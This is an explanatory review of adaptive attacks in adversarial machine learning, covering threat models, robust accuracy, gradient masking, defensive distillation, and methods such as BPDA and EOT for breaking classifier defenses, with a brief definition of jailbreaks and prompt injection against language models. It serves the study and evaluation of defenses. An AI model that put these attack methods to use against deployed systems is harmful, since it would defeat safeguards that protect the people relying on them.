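# Adaptive attacks as the reviewing standard for defenses in adversarial machine learning

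## What a claim of robustness says

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. Much of the work concerns classifiers, models that take an input such as a photograph and return a label such as "panda". Over the past decade or so, researchers have proposed many defenses for classifiers, and other researchers have broken most of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers that propose a defense soon turn out to be wrong. Because of this record, anyone who proposes a defense is expected to first try to break it with an adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed, with knowledge of that defense, to defeat it. The way researchers measure robustness explains this expectation.

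### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures of different things that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. For each picture, they computed a barely visible change that made AlexNet label it an ostrich.

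The best-known case came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier's output went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. A person sees the same panda in both pictures. Researchers still study the phenomenon, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

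Random noise harms a classifier far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right on adversarial versions with far smaller changes. Testing a model on noisy inputs therefore reveals very little about what a deliberate attacker could do to it. An attacker searches for rare failures, which random tests are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

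A defense is any change meant to make such attacks fail. Some defenses retrain the model, some clean up the input before the model classifies it, and some refuse to classify inputs that look tampered with.

### The threat model

The claim "this classifier is robust" cannot be tested without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An attacker who may change an image without limit, for example, can always succeed by repainting a panda as a gibbon, which is not a failure of the classifier. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

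The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

A perturbation bound usually defines what the attacker may do. The attacker may change an input x to x′ only if the distance D(x, x′) is at most a small number ε. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the usual distances for images: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. With the last of these, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 levels.

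The bound is meant to keep the right answer the same. If ε is too large, the test is meaningless, because an attacker who may shift each pixel by half the brightness range can turn every image into the same gray square. Carlini and colleagues conceded that real attackers seldom respect such a bound, but they defended it as a precise test and thought that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

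A claim of robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model, its parameters (the numbers set in training) and the defense. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls the cases in between gray-box. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as the way to test a system against the worst case.

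### Robust accuracy

Once the threat model is fixed, robustness becomes a number. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. For a classifier f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x' :\, D(x_i,\,x')\,\le\,\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right]$$

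The term in brackets is 1 if the model labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum runs over every permitted version of the image, so the image scores 0 if the model mislabels even one of them. The formula then averages the scores over all images. An image that the model mislabels without any attack also scores 0, because the unchanged image is one of the permitted versions.

Researchers can easily estimate ordinary accuracy by running the model on a few thousand test inputs and counting the correct answers. The minimum in this formula is harder to find, because even a small photograph has more permitted versions than any computer could try, and for most networks nobody can calculate the worst one exactly. Researchers have to search for it, using procedures called attacks.

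### How attacks search

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient. During training, a computer works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and nudges the parameters to make the loss smaller. An attacker runs the same machinery with the roles exchanged. The parameters stay fixed, and the gradient now shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the loss larger. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

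$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss and θ is the parameters. Such a tiny change can do so much damage because images have so many pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If it has 100,000 inputs and its weights have an average size of 0.01, shifting every input by 0.007 in the harmful direction moves the total by 7. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the method to work.

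The single step finds the exact worst case for a linear two-way classifier, but it is a guess for a deep network, because the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance from that image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noted that the method's inventors designed it for speed rather than to find the best attack.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. The attacker starts from a random point within the bound, takes a step of size α, and recomputes the gradient at the new point. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the procedure moves the image back to the nearest permitted point (the "projection"); with a limit on each pixel, this just means trimming any pixel that has drifted further than ε from its original value. In symbols, with Π for the projection:

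$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied how well this works. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it ended at nearly the same loss almost every time. From this they conjectured that, for the networks they had examined, no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They allowed that the search might have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

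The same search also serves as a defense. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the images that the attack produces. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

S is the set of permitted changes. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most harmful permitted change. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters for which even that change does little harm. How well this works depends on how good the inner search is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on single-step examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger values of ε, networks trained this way had no resistance to the many-step attack, because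 they had learned to cope only with the narrow set of changes that the single-step method produces. Networks trained against projected gradient descent held up much better but were less accurate on clean photographs, where one network scored 87.3% after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

### Every measured figure is an upper bound

Suppose a researcher tests a defended classifier on 100 images, and it labels 90 of them correctly when there is no attack. Attacks A and B both stay within the bound. Attack A flips 40 of the 90 to a wrong label, so a researcher who ran only A would report a robust accuracy of 50%. Attack B flips 55, so one who ran only B would report 35%. Some images fall to both attacks, and together the two flip 70 distinct images. A researcher who ran both, and counted an image as correct only if both attacks failed on it, would report 20%.

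All three papers report accurate counts for the same classifier, but at least two of them overstate its robust accuracy, and quite possibly all three do. Nobody has shown that the last 20 images are safe. Two attacks failed on them, but a third might succeed on some or all of them.

Every empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same test images. By definition, the true figure takes the minimum over every permitted version of each image, while an experiment takes it over only the few versions its attacks produced, and a minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower. Adding another attack, counted image by image, can therefore lower the measured figure or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. This holds only if the attacks obey the threat model. An attack that breaks a defense with changes larger than ε may be important, but it does not refute the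 robustness claim.

The reported accuracy also depends on how the results of several attacks are combined. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to take the worst result for each image and then average, which gives the 20% above, instead of averaging for each attack and reporting the lowest average, which would give 35%. They add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined figure, so the gap in this invented example is wider than a typical one.

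Real measurements show the same slide. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with ε = 8:

| Attack on the same network | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |

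Had they stopped at the single-step attack, they would have reported about ten points more robustness for a network that was no different.

An evaluation can overstate robustness by far more than ten points. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-tested several recent defenses with a stronger attack. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a 2017 defense, on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% under the original style of evaluation to less than 10% under the new attack with the same bound. They also described how this kind of error differs from the error in ordinary testing. The error rate on a normal test set may be too high or too low by chance, but it is right on average. The error rate under an attack can only be too low, and a larger test set does not correct it. The size of the underestimate depends on the model as well as the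 attack. One common cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

A failed attack is thus weak evidence of robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that an attack that finds no adversarial example within ε does not guarantee that none exists there. The inventor of the defense also usually chooses the attack, and unlike in most machine learning experiments, putting in little effort gives a better result.

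Robustness can sometimes be proved mathematically. A proof that no permitted change can fool the model on a given image gives a lower bound on robustness that no later attack can reduce. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available. But the proofs cover only the specific images checked, and in 2019 they mostly worked for networks designed with the proof in mind, while the best unproved defenses appeared to be far more robust. Most claims of robustness have therefore relied on the failure of attacks.

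### The attacker knows the system

The field follows cryptography in deciding how hard an attack should try and how much the attacker may know. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing harm. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines the modern version, in which a cipher's security must lie in its keys alone and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Any secret may leak, so a designer should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace, and a key is much easier to replace than the design of a whole system.

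Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning. A defense may keep something secret if its owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The method of defense itself may never be kept secret. White-box testing therefore became the default for defenses against adversarial examples, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less, and the reverse does not hold.

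Language models face two attacks of their own. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text placed in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it follow a third party's instructions instead of its user's. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for some attacks by the user.

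## Gradient masking, or how a weak defense looks strong

Gradient masking made many defenses look strong when their inventors tested them, because it hides adversarial examples from an attack without removing them.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, distinguishes masking from real robustness by their effect on the decision boundary, where the model's label changes. Real robustness moves the boundary further from the image, while masking leaves it close by and turns the gradient so that it no longer points toward it.

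Gomes produced an extreme case by training a network on single-step adversarial examples with ε = 16. The network labelled 71% of untouched photographs correctly, but 77% after a single-step attack with ε = 8, and 88.5% with ε = 16. Under projected gradient descent it got none right. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient for networks like this one and found that it climbs steeply right next to the image, then quickly drops, so a single large step overshoots the peak. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same weakness in networks trained this way. These networks learn the masking during training, without anyone designing it. Gomes also argues that masking comes in degrees, and that researchers should measure it rather than only check whether it is present.

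### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it as a way to harden almost any neural network classifier. Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and hoped the imitation itself would make the second network harder to fool.

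The method changes the last step of the classifier. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities. Distillation adds a constant T, the temperature:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". The developer then trains a second network on these probabilities at the same temperature, and resets the temperature to 1 when that network is put to use. Papernot and colleagues expected the extra information in the probabilities to keep the second network from overfitting.

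Papernot and colleagues tested distillation against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and let it alter up to 112 pixels or color values per image. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The gradients also nearly disappeared. The average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with only 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother and therefore safer. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but wrote that if an attacker knew about the defense, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

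Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found out how within a year. During training, softmax runs at a temperature of 100, which divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to produce confident answers. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

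A two-label example shows what this does to the gradient. With logits of 5 and 0, softmax gives the leading label a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient is proportional to 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.007, which is small but usable. With logits of 500 and 0, that product is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The model assigns the same label in both cases and switches labels at the same inputs, but in the second case the attacker has no gradient to follow.

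Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With that and two other small changes to the original attack, they made the distilled network classify 96.4% of digits as a label of their choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on only 86% of digits with an undefended network, although they noted that they had tuned it for distilled ones.

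Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presents three new attacks, one for each of the usual distances. These attacks work directly on the logits, avoiding softmax. All three succeeded on every image, for both digits and CIFAR-10. Distillation forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes. For digits, the average Euclidean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2.

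The most telling experiment in that paper varied the temperature. With the old attack, Papernot and colleagues had seen the success rate on digits fall from 91% at a temperature of 1 to under 1% at 100, so the defense seemed to grow stronger as the temperature rose. With the new attack, Carlini and Wagner found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find, so the temperature had only affected how badly the old attack failed.

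They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an undefended network and adjusted them until that network was very confident in the wrong label. When the confidence was high enough, all of the examples fooled the distilled network too. Such transfer attacks matter for any defense that masks gradients, since the attacker can use gradients from another model.

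Papernot and McDaniel (2016) had reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also resisted the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that this attack kept failing even after they divided the logits by T, and wrote that they could not explain why. The defense still failed, because other attacks succeeded every time. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can now evade the original method and proposes a variant.

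Carlini and Wagner advised anyone who sees an attack fail against a new defense to find out why, and in this case the cause was a rounding error.

### Seven of nine defenses at one conference

By 2018, researchers routinely tested their defenses against many-step attacks, and some new defenses seemed to survive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defenses from one year of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They attacked all nine defenses in accepted papers that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no mathematical proof of it. This excluded two defenses with proofs and one that was claimed to have only black-box robustness. Because they attacked every defense that met these criteria, they could not have picked only the weak ones.

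"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defense's design. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each defense's paper had set.

| Defense | What it does | Problem with the gradients | Accuracy under the new attacks |
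|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs with unusual distances to their neighbors | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Random | 0% |
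| PixelDefend | Nudges the image toward a more typical one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on many-step adversarial examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples from an earlier model | None found | 15% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the datasets and bounds differ. Defense-GAN, for example, was tested only on handwritten digits, a much easier task than CIFAR-10.

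The two defenses that held were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy much below what had been claimed for either, but a defense can hold in this sense and still be weak. The paper on cascade adversarial training had used a good attack and reported only 16% accuracy. At the same perturbation bound, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%.

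Some of the defeats come with qualifications. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, and its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense. For PixelDefend, the attackers substituted a newer version of its generative model because a trained copy was available. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar image that a generative network can produce. They showed that some of the images the network can produce are themselves adversarial, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged and misclassify them. The real version does the replacement imperfectly, which often spoils the attack, and their best success rate was 45%.

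### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding with ten levels, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel occasionally flips one digit but usually changes none, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). An attack runs the network forward to get the output, then backward to get the gradient. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone, and on the backward pass it swaps the troublesome step for a smoother function that behaves similarly. In the simplest case, the defense first cleans the image with some function g and then passes it to an ordinary classifier f. Cleaning is supposed to leave the image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend on the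 backward pass that g does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change x̂.

An example with a single number shows how this works. Suppose an input x gets label A if its score is positive and label B if it is negative, and the score is

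$$s(x) = q(x) - 0.55$$

where q rounds x to the nearest 0.1. The input is 0.62 and ε is 0.1. Rounding gives 0.6, so the score is 0.05 and the label is A. The attacker wants a negative score and asks for the gradient. Around 0.62 the rounded value stays at 0.6 whichever way x moves, so the gradient is exactly zero. The attack stays put, and a researcher who ran it would count this input as robust.

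With BPDA, the attacker treats q as the identity on the backward pass. The approximate gradient is then 1, so lowering x lowers the score. The attacker moves x down by the full ε, to 0.52. The forward pass still uses the real q, which rounds 0.52 to 0.5, so the score is −0.05 and the label flips to B.

The label changes at x = 0.55 with or without the rounding, so the defense has not moved the boundary. The input is 0.07 from it in both cases.

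BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps than usual. Athalye and colleagues found that the forward pass still has to use the real function. When they used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. The inventors had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone, and this attack reduced it to 0%. With adversarial training added, the reported accuracy of 80% fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined model had been trained against the inventors' own weaker attack, so it learned to resist only that attack.

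### Random gradients and EOT

Other defenses make a random choice each time they classify an image. One of the nine scales the image to a random size and pads it with blank pixels at random before classification. The gradient then depends on the size and position chosen. An attacker who computes it for only one choice finds a change to the image that works for that size and position, but the defense uses different ones the next time.

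Expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from earlier work by Athalye and others, attacks the average over all draws. If t is a random transformation from a distribution 𝒯, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker estimates it from k draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

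Averaging helps because the noise partly cancels while the useful direction adds up. Suppose that for some pixel the gradient from a single draw points the right way 60% of the time and the wrong way, with equal strength, the other 40%. The average over 25 draws points the wrong way only about 15% of the time. This improvement gives the attacker a large advantage over many steps and many thousands of pixels.

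The paper that introduced random resizing and padding tested an attack on a small fixed set of sizes and positions, reported 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to bring the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defense got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which the original paper had tested only with a single-step attack.

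Attacks on some defenses need both remedies. Two of the input transformations make random choices when rebuilding parts of the image and have no useful derivative, so the attack used BPDA to approximate the gradient for each random draw and then averaged the gradients.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A gradient can also become too small or too large to use when a defense runs a long chain of computations, because each step multiplies the gradient by another factor. Multiplying a hundred factors of 0.5 gives about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 2 give about 10³⁰.

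PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model that has learned what ordinary photographs look like to rebuild the image step by step into a more probable one within a small distance. The paper reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier behind the defense. It considered an attack through the whole process but dismissed it because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. With BPDA, the attacker avoids differentiating through the process by treating it as the identity on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 9%, in line with the result of Uesato and colleagues.

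Athalye and colleagues describe another way around long chains, called reparameterization. If the defense always turns an image into one from some restricted set, the attacker can search only within that set, using a function h that produces only such images and has good gradients. The defense then leaves these images unchanged. They used this method to show that adversarial examples exist among the images that Defense-GAN can generate.

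### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks. Many small steps should do at least as well as one big one.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge.
- An attack with no bound still fails on some images. Without a bound, no classifier should get anything right.
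- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients do not. They suggest trying 100,000 random points or more within the bound.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

Some of the nine papers showed these signs in their own results. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. Against Defense-GAN, an unbounded attack succeeded at most 30% of the time.

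The signs also help detect gradient masking in networks that weren't built as defenses. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied networks trained with differential privacy, a method that limits and blurs what a model learns from any single training record. Earlier researchers had found that some privacy settings seemed to make networks more robust. Boenisch and colleagues used a longer list of seven signs, which includes the rule that more attack steps should bring more success. With one network and heavy noise, the success rate of projected gradient descent stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. They concluded that the training had masked the gradients by accident.

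### Why passing the checks proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might miss some cases. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nonetheless began to claim that their defenses' robustness was real if the defenses showed none of the signs.

Popovic and colleagues offered a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. Its inventors had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained it on 100 kinds of photograph with ε = 4, alongside the same adversarially trained network without noise. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, the noise seemed to help: the network without it scored 50.9% and the network with it scored 60.6%. But when they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of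 the noise, the noisy network fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made it weaker. The counterexample is slightly weaker because Popovic and colleagues relied on the inventors' results for the five checks and did not report running the checks on their own models.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, ran the checks on four defenses with no random parts while studying a less obvious problem. Many attacks try to raise the margin, which is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the correct one. They can do this by raising the wrong logit or lowering the correct one. If the gradient for one of these is much larger and points in a bad direction, it outweighs the other. In their example, the input is a single number that the attacker may move by up to 2 either way. The correct label's logit falls quickly as the number increases, so the attack moves up and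 stops at +2, where the model still predicts the correct label, although the prediction would have flipped at −2.

These gradients are not missing, random or vanishing. All four defenses passed all five checks. Ma and colleagues then attacked the two parts of the margin separately before attacking the whole, a method they call margin decomposition. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and includes AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

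| Defense | Projected gradient descent | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6% | 39.9% | 34.2% |

Running projected gradient descent with more restarts and steps hardly helped. With 100 restarts of 400 steps each, it still left adversarial interpolation at 70.7% accuracy. AutoAttack, which already existed, exposed these defenses better than margin decomposition alone, so researchers did not need a new idea to do it.

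The results of these checks also depend on who runs them and how. Ma and colleagues reported that an unbounded attack beat adversarial interpolation on every image. Gomes ran an unbounded attack on the same defense and found 4% of images still classified correctly, which is a warning sign. When Gomes doubled ε from 8 to 16, nine other published defenses lost at least 26 percentage points of accuracy, while adversarial interpolation lost 3.5. Ma and colleagues had tested a larger bound only by removing the bound altogether, which hides how little accuracy the defense loses when ε doubles.

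A clean result also proves little for a more basic reason. Four of the five checks compare an attack with another attack, or with itself at a different setting, so the results can look normal when every attack fails for the same reason. The remaining check, that an unbounded attack should always succeed, is little evidence of whether the attack works inside a small bound.

### Testing the attack

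Later researchers therefore looked for ways to test the attack itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2022) proposes monitoring the attack as it runs, using six indicators that can be checked automatically. These include whether the gradient is missing, whether the model's output changes from one run to the next, and whether the attack stopped while it was still making progress. Another indicator catches a programming mistake in which the attack finds a successful adversarial example but returns its last point, which fails. Each indicator comes with a suggested fix. Pintor and colleagues tested the method on more than 15 models in three application areas and found that it could expose and repair weak evaluations.

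*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann and colleagues, tests an attack on a modified version of the defended network that is known to have adversarial examples. The researcher keeps most of the network and replaces its last layer with a new one that has only two labels. For each test image, the researcher trains this layer to give one label to points very near the image and the other to some points at the edge of the permitted region, which guarantees that an adversarial example exists within ε. If the attack cannot find one, it is too weak for this defense, and its failure against the original network is not evidence that the network is robust.

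Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses. In 11 cases the attack from the original paper failed the test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defenses passed it. A researcher could have run this test before publication, without knowing how to break the defense. An attack that passes the test does not prove that a defense is robust, because it may find the planted example but miss a harder one in the real network.

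## What counts as an adaptive attack

Researchers can use checks like these to find out that an attack is broken, but not to decide which attack to design for a new defense. Athalye and colleagues defined an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after every detail of the defense is final, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model.

Under the first condition, researchers who change a defense after testing it need a new attack for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data in ordinary machine learning, which researchers should use only after development is over. The last condition rules out limits on the attacker's computation, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

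### Strong, white-box and borrowed attacks

An attack that is strong against one defense may be weak against another, so a strong attack is not necessarily adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of handwritten digits on which standard many-step attacks made little progress. Trying random changes a few thousand times cut the classifier's accuracy below 50%. This worked because the classifier made random choices and occasionally mislabelled even unmodified digits, so repeated attempts were enough to produce errors.

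A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, but the attack is adaptive only if it is designed to defeat the defense. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which proposes a defense that adds noise to images when the model is used, assumes an attacker who has full access to the model's weights and gradients but does not know about the defense, so the attack is white-box but not adaptive. An attack can also be adaptive without white-box access. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adaptive attackers who can only query the model get past leading defenses that alter its outputs.

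People most often confuse an adaptive attack with a known attack that was adaptive when someone first designed it. EOT, which averages over a defense's random choices, worked well against random resizing. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that its defense withstands two "adaptive attacks", both published methods, one of which is EOT. But this defense distorts the model's outputs in a fixed way, and as the paper itself explains, averaging does not remove a fixed distortion, so withstanding EOT is very weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings only against existing defenses, so these attacks may well fail on a new defense for reasons unrelated to robustness.

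### Ten detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied ten methods from seven recent papers and showed how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Most of these methods try to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than label them correctly.

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works but has to train a copy on other data, attack the copy, and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also work on the original.

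The table shows results for the first two attackers. Distances are the average Euclidean distance between the original and adversarial images, so a larger number means the attacker had to make a bigger change.

| Method | How it works | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label | Retrains the classifier with an eleventh label, "adversarial" | Catches 98.5% on digits | Always succeeds; distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
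| Second network | Trains a separate network as a detector | Catches 98% on digits | Always succeeds; 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Inner layers | Trains a detector on the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds; 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Image components | Looks for patterns that natural images rarely contain | Works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| Reduced input | Lets the classifier see only the main patterns | Not reported | Easier than with an ordinary undefended network |
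| Inner-layer components | Looks for unusual patterns in the inner layers | First stage catches 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Batch comparison | Tests whether a set of images differs statistically from natural ones | Catches nothing | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Measures how close an image is to the training images | Works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; 2.05 to 3.81 |
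| Dropout | Switches off random neurons and checks whether the answer changes | Catches 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; 2.05 to 3.68 |
| Blur | Blurs the image before classifying it | Undoes 80% of low-confidence examples | Succeeds; no increase |

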